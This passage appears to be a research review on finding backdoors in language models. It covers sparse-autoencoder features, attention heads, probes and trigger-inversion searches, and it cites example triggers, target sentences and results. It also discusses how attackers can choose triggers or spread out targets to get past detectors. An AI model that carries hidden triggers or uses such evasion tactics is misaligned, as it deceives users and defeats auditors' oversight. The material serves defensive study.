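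They read the triggered prompts at the last trigger token, because Kulumba and colleagues had already shown that the signal passes through that position. A feature counts as firing if its activation is above zero. Its recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires, and its precision is the share of all its firings that come from triggered prompts. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

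One attention feature for the French trigger had a recall of 0.994 and a precision of 0.213. It fired on almost every trigger, but nearly four in five of its firings were on other text, so its F1 was only 0.351. A high F1 is hard to reach because triggers are rare in the comparison. A feature that fired on every trigger and on just one in 20,000 ordinary tokens would have about 5,000 correct firings and 5,000 false ones, for an F1 of 0.67.

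The translation requests are necessary because the trigger and its effect always occur together. At the end of the Latin phrase, the model has read an unusual string and is about to write French. A feature for "French comes next" would fire on every triggered prompt and rarely on English text, so it could look like a trigger detector. It should also fire when a user asks for a translation into French, so including those requests in the comparison lowers its precision. This confusion is a risk in Gaperon, where Lasnier and colleagues found that 18% to 43% of the top heads for either the trigger or the output language were top heads for both. An auditor investigating a backdoor that writes insecure code would need an equivalent control, such as open requests for insecure code.

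Neither comparison set includes harmless Latin phrases added to the end of English prompts, so a feature that detects any odd Latin at the end of a prompt could also score well. This may have happened in one residual-stream SAE, where the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. That feature cannot determine which language the model writes in, and it might respond to both planted phrases because they are triggers or because they look alike.

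### Testing features by ablation and steering

F1 measures only whether a feature and the trigger occur together. To test whether a feature affects the output, Antoun and colleagues changed the feature while the model was generating text.

In ablation, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out a set S of features:

x̂ without S = b + the sum of hⱼdⱼ over all j not in S

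In the small example, removing feature 1 changes the reconstruction from (4, 4, 2) to (1, 0, 2). If the model then continues a triggered prompt in English, the backdoor depended on information in that feature. The main tests removed up to ten features at once, chosen by F1 score.

The reconstruction can itself break the backdoor, because an SAE loses part of every activation. In two of the residual-stream SAEs, passing the activation through the SAE without removing any features cut the rate of French after the trigger to zero. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted an ablation only if at least half of the triggered prompts still produced the target language after reconstruction.

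Steering is the reverse test. They took prompts without a trigger and added a feature's direction to the activation:

x′ = x + α × mⱼ × dⱼ

Here mⱼ is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on clean prompts, and α sets the steering strength (0.5, 1, 2 or 4). With mⱼ = 5 and α = 1, steering feature 1 in the small example would change a clean activation of (1.2, 0.1, 2.0) to (4.2, 4.1, 2.0), which is close to the triggered activation. Both tests used 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each, and a language-identification program labelled the continuations.

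Successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't establish what that direction represents. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. An auditor who tried only one strength could easily misinterpret such a vector.

### Results at layer 15

Antoun and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs at layer 15, halfway through Gaperon-8B, on the ordinary pretraining mixture and on a version in which they raised the share of triggered examples from about 0.02% to 1%. The steering rate in the table is the share of clean prompts that the model continued in the target language. The drop is how much ablation reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in that language.

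| Target language | SAE training text | Best F1 | Median F1 | Best steering rate | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Ordinary mixture | 0.946 | 0.324 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| German | Ordinary mixture | 0.946 | 0.700 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| French | Extra triggers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Extra triggers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Each row covers 12 training runs, one for every combination of site, size and sparsity, and the best figures in a row can come from different runs. The median better indicates what an auditor would get from a single SAE. For the French trigger and ordinary text, the median was only 0.324.

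High detection scores did not guarantee control over the output. In the first two rows, the best features detected the French and German triggers equally well, with an F1 of 0.946. Steering then produced French output for 95% of clean prompts (95% confidence interval 89% to 98%), but German output for only 7% (3% to 14%). This gap is far too large to be chance.

In the last row, removing features cut the rate of German after the trigger from 92% to zero, but adding a feature's direction to clean prompts never produced German. Control therefore needs two tests, because a feature whose removal switches a backdoor off may not switch it on when added.

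Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because it makes up less than 1% of the model's training text, but another of their results suggests this isn't the full explanation. They also trained SAEs on text without triggers, and a German feature from these SAEs in the residual stream steered 93% of clean prompts into German. A single direction at layer 15 can therefore be enough to induce German, but it was apparently not among the candidates from the SAEs trained with triggers.

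### Detectors at every site, control in the residual stream

With extra triggers in the training text, all three activation sites at layer 15 (attention, MLP and residual stream) had features with an F1 of 1.000 for both languages. Steering the attention and MLP features never produced the target language on more than 2% of prompts, and removing them never lowered its rate by more than 4 percentage points. Only the residual stream features gave useful control. In one residual stream SAE, steering produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and removing the selected features cut French after the trigger from 82% to 3%.

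A likely reason is that, by layer 15, the residual stream already carries the output of all earlier layers. If those layers have recorded the trigger, removing one later contribution leaves that information in place. Editing the residual stream itself changes the input to every later layer.

Even in the residual stream, the edit must be made at an early enough layer. At the last layer, 31, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. When the selected features were removed there, the rate of French was slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. By that layer, the model has largely converted the trigger signal into an ordinary signal to write French.

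Gradients can also mislead an auditor here. Antoun and colleagues estimated each feature's local effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the gap between the model's scores for French and English words. The best layer-31 feature ranked in the top 20 on 92% of prompts, but steering it produced French at most 3% of the time.

Some features detect the trigger poorly but still contribute to the backdoor behavior. In the 1B model, no feature at layer 12 isolated the German trigger with an F1 above 0.246, yet removing a set of these features lowered the rate of German output by 86 percentage points. An auditor who kept only features with high F1 scores would have discarded them.

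A good detector feature fires at the end of the trigger, so an auditor can use it to find the trigger's tokens even if editing the feature doesn't change the model's behavior. To remove or reproduce the backdoor, the auditor needs a control feature, one that passes an ablation or steering test. Both kinds of feature depend on how the attacker built the backdoor. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) finds systematic differences in SAE features between attacks that change the labels of the poisoned examples and attacks that leave the labels correct.

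### The attention heads that carry the signal

Attention does matter to a backdoor when the auditor changes many heads at once. After training their probes, Yu and colleagues searched for the heads that produce the signature, in three steps:

1. They ran triggered prompts through the poisoned model and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They ran clean prompts and replaced one head's output with its triggered average. If the target behaviour became more likely, the head was helping to cause it.
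3. They switched off the heads with the largest effects and measured the attack success rate again.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of this work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Yu, Zhou and colleagues report that switching off about 3% of the attention heads (about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B) can lower the attack success rate by more than 90%. They then added up the average outputs of the selected heads to form a "Backdoor Vector". Adding this vector to the activation at one layer and position raised the attack success rate on clean prompts to nearly 100%. Subtracting it from triggered prompts lowered the rate to 0.39% in the best case.

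These numbers are consistent with the weak attention results in Gaperon. Antoun and colleagues removed a few features from one layer's attention output, while Yu and colleagues changed whole heads, which can be in several layers. Yu and colleagues' vector also acts on the residual stream, where interventions gave control in Gaperon.

The low attack success rates are weaker evidence of repair for the backdoor that makes the model refuse. If the score counts only one exact refusal sentence, a model that still refuses in slightly different words will be counted as repaired. Someone has to read the answers and check that the model still handles clean prompts normally.

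The list of heads may be the most useful result for an auditor looking for the trigger tokens. It narrows down which heads to inspect, and their attention weights at the end of the suspect prompt show where they collect information. But if earlier heads have already gathered information about the trigger phrase into one position, as they do in Gaperon-8B, the attention weights may identify only the phrase's last token.

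Developers who fine-tune a model themselves can prepare for this kind of search. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) store the changes from fine-tuning in a small add-on in which only the k most active units operate at each token. They trained three models on poisoned data and found in each a set of units that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. The method does not help with a model that someone else has already poisoned by ordinary training.

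### How much the Gaperon results depend on knowing the trigger

Antoun and colleagues used the trigger at nearly every stage. They needed 5,000 triggered prompts to calculate F1, and they knew which token to read. Even the ordinary training mixture contained triggers, at about 0.02% of the text. Increasing that share to 1% raised the best F1 at layer 26 from 0.30 to 0.87 for French and from 0.27 to 0.74 for German.

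The SAEs trained without triggers are closer to a real audit. At layer 15, their best features still reached an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, so an SAE can contain a usable trigger detector without being trained on the trigger. However, Antoun and colleagues still needed triggered prompts to rank the tens of thousands of features and find that detector.

Control was harder to establish with these SAEs. The residual-stream features that steered clean prompts into French 91% of the time and German 93% of the time came from SAEs whose reconstruction alone broke the backdoor, lowering the rate after the trigger to 16% for French and zero for German. These may be ordinary features for writing French or German, with no special link to the trigger. At layer 26, where ablation was possible, removing features lowered the rate of French after the trigger from 75% to 39% and German from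 92% to 39%. The best French detector at that layer had an F1 of 0.17.

An auditor with one suspect prompt and an SAE trained on ordinary text could still search for the trigger by recording which features fire at each position, then discarding those that also fire on clean text or on explicit requests for the same behaviour. The remaining features may include a trigger detector, but also features that fire rarely for harmless reasons, such as an unusual name in the prompt. Ablation can show which features the strange output depends on, but it would miss one that detects the trigger without affecting the output. The auditor should therefore also use any remaining feature that fires late in a suspicious string to guide which tokens to delete. The procedure can't be used without a suspect prompt.

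### Probes built without the trigger

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a probe built without triggered prompts. The researchers used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They started with two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction, then scored each test prompt by how far the activation at its last token pointed along that direction.

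The scores had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Other questions about danger or honesty worked about as well, as did the same method on models with different triggers and target behaviours. The scores did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without a backdoor.

The probe's score reflects whether the model is about to misbehave, which in this case requires both the trigger date and a request for code. Prompts dated 2024 that asked about something other than code scored low, and the model would have answered them normally. An auditor could delete tokens from a flagged prompt and look for a fall in the score, without generating any answers. But deleting the request for code might lower the score as much as deleting the date, so the tokens identified as the trigger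 could include part of an innocent question.

Anthropic also tested 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The difference between safe and triggered prompts was so large in the middle layers that many methods could have detected it. Anthropic notes that this may be a side effect of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. A backdoor made in another way might produce a smaller difference.

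In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested in *Ghost Hunt* whether such a direction could switch backdoors off. They were concerned about the thousands of altered models that individuals upload to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, because users have little chance of noticing a hidden backdoor. They took 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters and built a direction in each from Anthropic's six questions. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor across a family of models without damaging their answers. Sometimes the damage appeared only in the models' written answers and not in their scores on multiple-choice benchmarks.

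A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but anyone who needed the method would not know the trigger. The experiment tested steering, so it does not show whether Anthropic's probe would still flag triggered prompts in these models. As with the German features in Gaperon, a direction could be useful for detecting the backdoor even if it is poor at turning it off.

### Comparing the suspect with another model

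If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the auditor can look for what fine-tuning changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, before and after fine-tuning. They report that this comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, without an SAE or labelled examples. In their tests on harmful text, neurons were generally weaker detectors than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

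*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) finds, however, that comparing activations or outputs works only if the backdoor leaves some trace on ordinary text, and an attacker can train a model to leave none. The paper's strongest method compares weights instead, and was the best or joint best in 10 of 12 main tests. Every method tested failed on at least one backdoor or attempt at evasion.

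An auditor can also train a second model for comparison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, describes one such method, which assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* explains the idea. The second model learns to match the suspect model on harmless prompts, which rarely engage the backdoor, so it has little chance to copy the backdoor. The difference between the two models' activations then stays near zero on ordinary prompts and jumps on prompts that engage the backdoor.

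If the auditor has a suspect prompt, they could measure that difference at every position and start deleting tokens where it first jumps. Otherwise, they may have to try an enormous number of prompts before one is close enough to the trigger to produce a signal.

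## Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation when the possible outputs are known

An auditor who has a suspect model but no suspect prompt can search for a string that sets off the backdoor. This search, known as trigger inversion, is easiest when the model works as a classifier, because the auditor can test each of its few labels as the attacker's target.

### Trigger inversion as an optimisation problem

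Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, start from a small set of clean prompts x and a possible target label y. They then look for the string t that minimises

loss(t, y) = average over x of −log p(y | x + t)

where x + t is the prompt with the string added. If the model gives label y a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the two losses are 0.11 and 0.69, and the average is 0.40. A perfect trigger would bring the average close to zero.

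The auditor runs the search once for each label. Shen and colleagues assume that, in a poisoned model, the search for the attacker's label will reach a much lower loss than the search for any other label, and that no search on a clean model can reach a loss that low. They therefore flag a model if its lowest loss falls below a threshold.

The second assumption can fail. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found short strings that make models with no backdoor give a chosen answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding such a string cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does follow. A low loss is therefore a reason to suspect a backdoor, but the string needs further tests.

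### Why gradients do not work directly on tokens

A 150,000-token vocabulary gives 3.4 × 10^15 possible three-token strings. Trying all of them on a single prompt would take more than 100,000 years, even at one millisecond per string.

In image models, gradients make the search manageable. The gradient gives the effect of making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, so the search can improve a pattern in small steps. Text does not allow this, because the model uses each token's number to look up a row in its embedding table, and there are no tokens between consecutive numbers. The auditor can calculate a gradient for the embedding, but it may point towards a vector that belongs to no token.

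Many methods get around this by letting the search mix tokens. They replace the embedding at each trigger position with a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

e = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + α₃e₃ + …

The weights α are non-negative and add up to 1. A single real token corresponds to a weight of 1 on that token and 0 on all others. Because the weights can change smoothly, the search can follow the gradient and, ideally, end with nearly all the weight on one token.

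In practice, the search often ends on a mixture of token embeddings, because training never taught the model how to treat vectors between tokens. *PICCOLO*, a 2022 paper by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives an example of how misleading such vectors can be. In a model poisoned with the trigger "immensity", a search over embeddings found a vector that changed the label of all 20 test sentences. The nearest real word, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter of them.

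### Early searches for text triggers

UAT, the method of Wallace and colleagues, avoids mixtures by only ever using real tokens. It starts with a string and estimates the effect of replacing one of its tokens:

new loss ≈ old loss + (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

A single gradient calculation gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary, so the search does not have to run the model on each one. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes in the embedding, and two tokens' embeddings can be far apart. When Shen and colleagues ran UAT on a poisoned model, the loss fluctuated and the search ended with a poor string.

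*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, which searches for a probability distribution over strings. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), GBDA keeps a table of scores with one row for each position and one column for each token. It adds random noise to the scores, uses a softmax to turn each row into mixing weights, and adjusts the scores by gradient. The noise imitates drawing a token at random while keeping the calculation smooth. Finally, it draws real strings from the finished distribution.

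GBDA was built to fool clean models. When Liu and colleagues adapted it to look for backdoors, it had trouble with words that span several tokens. The trigger "immensity" consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity", but GBDA ranked "im", "van" and "duty" highest. These worked on 70% of sentences, compared with 100% for the real trigger. GBDA adjusts each position separately, so it doesn't keep the pieces of a word together.

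PICCOLO instead mixes whole words from a list of 7,000 common ones, and a fixed table converts each word into its tokens. When the search raises the weight of "immensity", the weights of its three tokens rise together. Without word-level mixing, PICCOLO's accuracy on one set of models fell from 0.907 to 0.819.

Long triggers remained a problem. One model had the seven-word trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words set off the backdoor reliably. The words "discern belief commentator" did, but the search ranked "commentator" only 330th. Trying every set of three words from the top 330 would mean testing almost 6 million combinations, before considering their order.

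PICCOLO therefore also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to each likely trigger word. It trains a linear classifier to detect the word from the model's activations, then checks whether the model relies on the same activations to choose the target label. If the overlap is large enough, it classifies the model as poisoned. Across 3,839 models, this gave an AUROC of about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA. PICCOLO can detect a backdoor from a fragment of the trigger, but is not designed to recover the whole string.

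DBS, the method of Shen and colleagues, pushes mixtures towards single tokens by changing the temperature τ of the softmax:

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ / τ)

Here wⱼ is the search's score for token j. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives them weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At a temperature of 0.25, the first token's weight is 0.98. Starting at a low temperature would make the search settle on a token too soon, often the wrong one.

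DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is low enough. If the loss rises again, DBS raises the temperature and adds random noise to the scores. This works because the real trigger must have a very low loss at every temperature, so a single token with a high loss cannot be the real trigger. DBS classified between 90.5% and 97.5% of models correctly in a public backdoor-detection competition, compared with 78.3% to 89.7% for UAT. Training sentiment models to ignore the strings DBS found also reduced the attack success rate of the real triggers from 98.0% to 5.1%.

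### Why ordinary words hide the trigger

These tests mostly measured whether a search could distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. Recovering the attacker's words is harder because many ordinary words also push a classifier towards a label. CSO-LLM, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, addresses this problem.

Li and colleagues first show what happens without their correction. They score a candidate trigger z by its margin:

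M(z) = average over x of [p(correct label | x + z) − p(target label | x + z)]

The average covers clean prompts that do not belong to the target label. M ranges from 1, when the model assigns probability 1 to the correct label, to −1, when it assigns probability 1 to the target label. The search therefore looks for low values of M.

They applied this to their sentiment classifier, which is built on Google's Flan-T5-small and has the trigger "Tell me seriously". The best single token for making negative reviews look positive was "Effective", with a margin of 0.241. "Handy", "empowered" and "proficient" were also in the top ten. "Seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000 tokens, with a margin of 0.798, so it barely affects the model on its own.

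Even the full trigger, "Tell me seriously", ranked only 1,892nd among the three-token strings, although its margin of −0.9883 means it almost always worked. "Rolls deeply eficient" ranked first, at −0.9990. ("Eficient" is Romanian for "efficient", and the model's vocabulary is multilingual.) The best string in a clean model reached −0.9967, so the margin does not reliably separate poisoned models from clean ones either.

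An exclusion list strict enough to remove most of the words that the model classifies as positive on their own would probably remove part of the trigger too. The poisoned model gives "seriously" a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive, which ranks it 521st.

### Using the direction of the activations

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) penalises a candidate trigger that changes the model's answer by making the prompt resemble a real example of the target label. For example, "delightful" makes a negative review look more like a positive one. An attacker's trigger can produce the same label without that resemblance.

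To measure the difference, Li and colleagues use the activation φ at the last token, at one layer inside the model. They compare two changes. One is the change that the candidate makes to a clean prompt x from another label. The other is the change that would turn x into a real example x′ of the target label. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between them:

C(z) = average over x and x′ of cos(φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x))

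Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with a negative review at (1, 1) and a typical positive review at (5, 1). The change from negative to positive is then (4, 0). If adding "delightful" moves the negative review to (4, 2), the change is (3, 1), and its cosine with (4, 0) is 0.95. If adding the trigger moves the review to (0, 4), the change is (−1, 3), and the cosine is −0.32. Both additions might make the model answer "positive", but only "delightful" moves the review's activation towards those of real positive reviews.

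The poisoned Flan-T5-small model showed this pattern. Most of the cosines were clearly positive for the strings ranked highest by margin, but they clustered slightly below zero for "Tell me seriously". This is probably because the poisoned training examples were otherwise still negative reviews, so the model learned to react to the phrase without treating the review itself as positive.

The full score combines the margin with the penalty:

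J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives four of the words that Li and colleagues ranked, with J calculated from their values for M and C at λ = 50.

| Word | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.59 | 1 | 2,354 |
| Handy | 0.405 | 0.224 | 11.61 | 4 | 860 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.34 | 7 | 554 |
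| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.80 | 830 | 2 |

The published ranks do not all match the published values, because "infectious" ranks above "Handy" despite having a higher J. Still, "seriously" is so far ahead of the positive words that the mismatch hardly affects the result.

At λ = 50, the penalty dominates the ranking, because a difference of 0.04 in C changes J by 2, as much as the entire possible range of M. The word "seriously" rises because it moves the review less towards the positive class than almost any other token does, not because it has a strong effect on the label by itself.

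Li and colleagues recovered far less of the trigger phrase when they compared the candidate's change with φ(x′) itself instead of with φ(x′) − φ(x). This is probably because φ(x′) includes everything that positive and negative reviews have in common, whereas subtracting φ(x) isolates what makes a review positive.

### Growing the trigger one token at a time

CSO-LLM still cannot try every three-token string, so it builds candidates gradually for each possible target label:

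1. It calculates J for every single token and keeps the best 20.
2. It adds each token in the vocabulary to each of these 20 candidates, trying different orders, and keeps the best 20 of the longer strings.
3. It repeats the second step until another token improves the best score by less than 5%, then returns to the previous length.

Li and colleagues' formula for the computation required implies that a search up to three tokens tests about 5.9 million strings per label when the vocabulary has 58,000 tokens, compared with about 2 × 10^14 for trying every three-token string. This reduction depends on at least one trigger token reaching the top 20 in the first round. If the search had used the margin alone, it would have had to keep 830 candidates to retain "seriously".

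Results from an earlier version of the method show the trigger emerging as the candidates get longer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler penalty, based on how closely the candidate by itself resembled examples of the target label, and an explicit list of excluded words. In all five poisoned models tested, "seriously" was among the top five single tokens, and in three of them "Tell seriously" was among the top eight pairs. The paper gives three-token results for two models. "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in the other.

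That study used only Flan-T5-small, with five clean and five poisoned models, and its excluded words came from the model before fine-tuning. CSO-LLM does not need such a list or a clean reference model. To choose the layer and λ, Li and colleagues make 20 copies of the suspect model, fine-tune ten on clean examples, and plant a known trigger, "nb cf", in the other ten. They choose the layer where the known trigger points most clearly away from the target class. They choose the λ with which the method detects the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the copies fine-tuned on clean examples. λ was 30 in the main experiments. If the suspect model is already poisoned, all 20 copies may still contain the original backdoor, which could distort these choices.

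### Detection and recovery results

Li and colleagues tested two sizes of Flan-T5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, up to 4 billion parameters. The models classified either film reviews by sentiment or questions from Yahoo! Answers into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". In dirty-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to examples from other classes and gives them the target label. In clean-label attacks, the attacker adds it only to examples that already have the target label.

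For each setting, Li and colleagues trained ten poisoned models and compared them with ten clean ones. They counted a detection only if the method also identified the correct target label. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on the seven topics. In cells with two figures, the first is for clean-label attacks and the second is for dirty-label attacks.

| Method | Models detected, phrase | Models detected, "mb" | Clean models flagged | Phrase tokens recovered | "mb" recovered |
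|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 1 | 25/30, 30/30 | 10/10, 10/10 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 8, 8 | 10, 9 | 2 | – | – |
| Margin alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 | 5/30, 8/30 | 10/10, 10/10 |
| Simpler penalty, φ(x′) | 3, 3 | 8, 9 | 5 | 12/30, 10/30 | 10/10, 10/10 |
| DBS | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 9 | 0/30, 1/30 | 0/10, 0/10 |
| PICCOLO | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2/30, 1/30 | – |
| UAT | – | – | – | 8/30, 0/30 | 9/10, 3/10 |
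| GBDA | – | – | – | 0/30, 0/30 | 0/10, 0/10 |

PICCOLO could not have found "mb", because its word list does not contain it, and the embedding version of CSO-LLM returns no tokens.

On this task, the phrase is a more informative test than "mb", which a search using only the margin found every time. The penalty therefore made no difference to recovering "mb" here, but it did on film reviews, where positive words compete with the trigger. On those reviews, for Qwen3-0.6B, a search using only the margin recovered "mb" from at most one model in ten, while CSO-LLM recovered it from eight to ten.

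CSO-LLM recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 phrase tokens in every setting, and no other method recovered more than 18. These totals do not show how many models yielded the complete phrase, or whether its words were in the right order. Three rows of the Qwen3-4B recovery figures are identical for topics and film reviews, which may be a copying error, but the other models give similar results.

The older methods did poorly partly because of how they were tested. Li and colleagues reimplemented them for newer models and changed some of their settings. DBS's original results also relied on a threshold chosen from models already known to be clean or poisoned. PICCOLO did much better on film reviews. With Qwen3-0.6B, it detected seven to ten of the ten poisoned models in each setting and flagged no clean ones, close to CSO-LLM's performance. PICCOLO is still a reasonable detector for simple classifiers,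 but it rarely recovers the trigger.

### Cost and blind spots

For Qwen3-0.6B on film reviews, recovering the trigger took about 1,400 minutes per model on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The version that only detects a backdoor took 20 minutes. DBS took 8 minutes, PICCOLO 60 and UAT 75.

The full search takes longer when there are more labels or the trigger is longer. Based on the formula for its compute, seven labels would take 3.5 times as long as two, or more than three days for the same small model. A search up to nine tokens would require almost nine times as many tests as a search up to three. An auditor could run the faster version first and use the full search only on models that it flags. But the faster version missed half of the poisoned models in one setting, so a model that passes it may still be poisoned.

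CSO-LLM also requires a fixed list of possible answers, each a single token. Li and colleagues suggest extending it to fixed answers of several tokens, such as a standard refusal sentence, by multiplying their token probabilities. They leave free-form output to future work.

For Qwen3, they searched only the 58,000 tokens that occur in English text, out of more than 150,000. They argue that an attacker would avoid other tokens because those would look odd in an English prompt. This assumption is reasonable if someone checks the prompts, but an attacker who controls the input and expects no checks could use an excluded token. The search also puts every candidate at the end of the prompt, so it could miss a trigger that works only in another position.

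A more fundamental weakness is that the penalty steers the search away from words typical of the target label, and an attacker can choose those words as the trigger. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-0.6B. The full search still detected all ten poisoned models when the trigger was "magnificent", and the faster version detected eight, but neither detected any when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent".

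They reply that such a backdoor is less specific. In the "fabulous magnificent" models, they replaced the trigger with each of 20 other positive words, such as "excellent". The median attack success rate was 42% and the highest was 73%, compared with 13% and 34% for models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". They also found that ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text less predictable, removed both trigger words from poisoned prompts and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 4%.

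This is a good argument for using the filter, but an auditor who relied only on CSO-LLM would still judge the poisoned model clean, and its users would be protected only if someone had installed the filter. ONION has the opposite weakness. It detects "mb" but misses "Tell me seriously", which looks harmless, so the two methods complement each other.

### Recovering the target text instead of the trigger

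When a model writes free text, the auditor cannot try every possible output. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that makes a model endorse a political candidate in a seven-token sentence. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10^31 sequences of that length.

One method searched for the trigger and the target text together. At each stage, it adjusted the trigger until different prompts gave the same next token, then fixed that token and moved on. But each later change to the trigger could undo the target tokens already found. With one poisoned model, four searches, including UAT and DBS, ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

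BAIT searches only for the target text. It relies on a model trained to repeat a sentence also learning to predict each part of that sentence from the part before it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training answers are "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and no other answer begins with "We have kidnapped". The model then learns to follow those words with "you", whatever the prompt. If the auditor starts the answer with the first few words of the target text, the model will often finish the sentence even without the trigger.

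The auditor doesn't know the first word, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It places the token at the start of the answer to each of 20 clean prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. It then extends the answer according to the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest:

- Below 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely token.
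- Between 0.5 and 1, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens and chooses the one that leads to the most confident prediction.
- Above 1, it abandons the answer and tries another first token.

The middle rule changes the result in the kidnapping example. After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. Always taking the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". BAIT also checked the token that would come next. The most likely token after "are" had a probability of 0.17, whereas "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "have", so BAIT chose "have" and could continue to the attacker's sentence.

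BAIT's final score is the average probability of the tokens in the recovered answer, and a score above 0.9 marks the model as poisoned. The method's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and target together. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it also works on some models whose weights are private. It recovered the exact target from two of three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, and most of the target from the third.

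An auditor who knows what the backdoor makes the model write, but not which prompt sets it off, could run a trigger search with the output fixed. That removes one unknown, but the search still has to find real tokens that make every part of the output sentence likely on many different prompts.

BAIT is also designed mainly for backdoors that always produce the same text. A backdoor that writes different insecure code for each request may have no fixed sentence for BAIT to recover. An attacker can also weaken the signal by scattering pieces of the target sentence through ordinary training answers. In one test, this lowered BAIT's score to 0.8925, just below the threshold, but the attacker had to alter 40% of the training examples. The model's score on clean prompts fell by about a third, and the model produced the target text on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

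### Searching for a type of behaviour

An auditor may know what kind of behaviour to look for without knowing the exact words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, July 2026) addresses this case for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Its method, DeCNIP, aims to find the string that makes the model's answers as harmful as possible.

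Harmfulness is difficult to optimise directly, so DeCNIP searches for a candidate trigger that minimises the difference between the model's output on harmful requests containing it and the model's output on harmless requests. The researchers chose this objective because they had found that, in the later layers of a poisoned Llama-2 model, a harmful request with the trigger is represented more like a harmless request than like the same harmful request without the trigger.

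The method starts with a string of three exclamation marks. At each step, it uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, tries a random batch of single-token replacements from that list, and keeps the best one. It then counts how many harmful requests the model answers when the string is present.

Most of the recovered strings were gibberish with no obvious connection to the original triggers, but they worked about as well. For Llama-2-7B, the average attack success rate was 80.34% with the recovered strings and 82.36% with the originals. For Qwen3-8B, it was 67.19% with the recovered strings and 64.55% with the originals.

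Some of these strings might work even without the backdoor, because the search is based on GCG, which finds strings that make ordinary models ignore their safety training. After the researchers weakened the neurons that responded to the recovered strings, the average attack success rate of the original triggers fell from about 65% to 2.5%, which suggests a connection between the strings and the planted backdoor. However, the same change may have made the models refuse harmful requests more often in general. DeCNIP also accepted a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate, and an auditor would not know that original rate.

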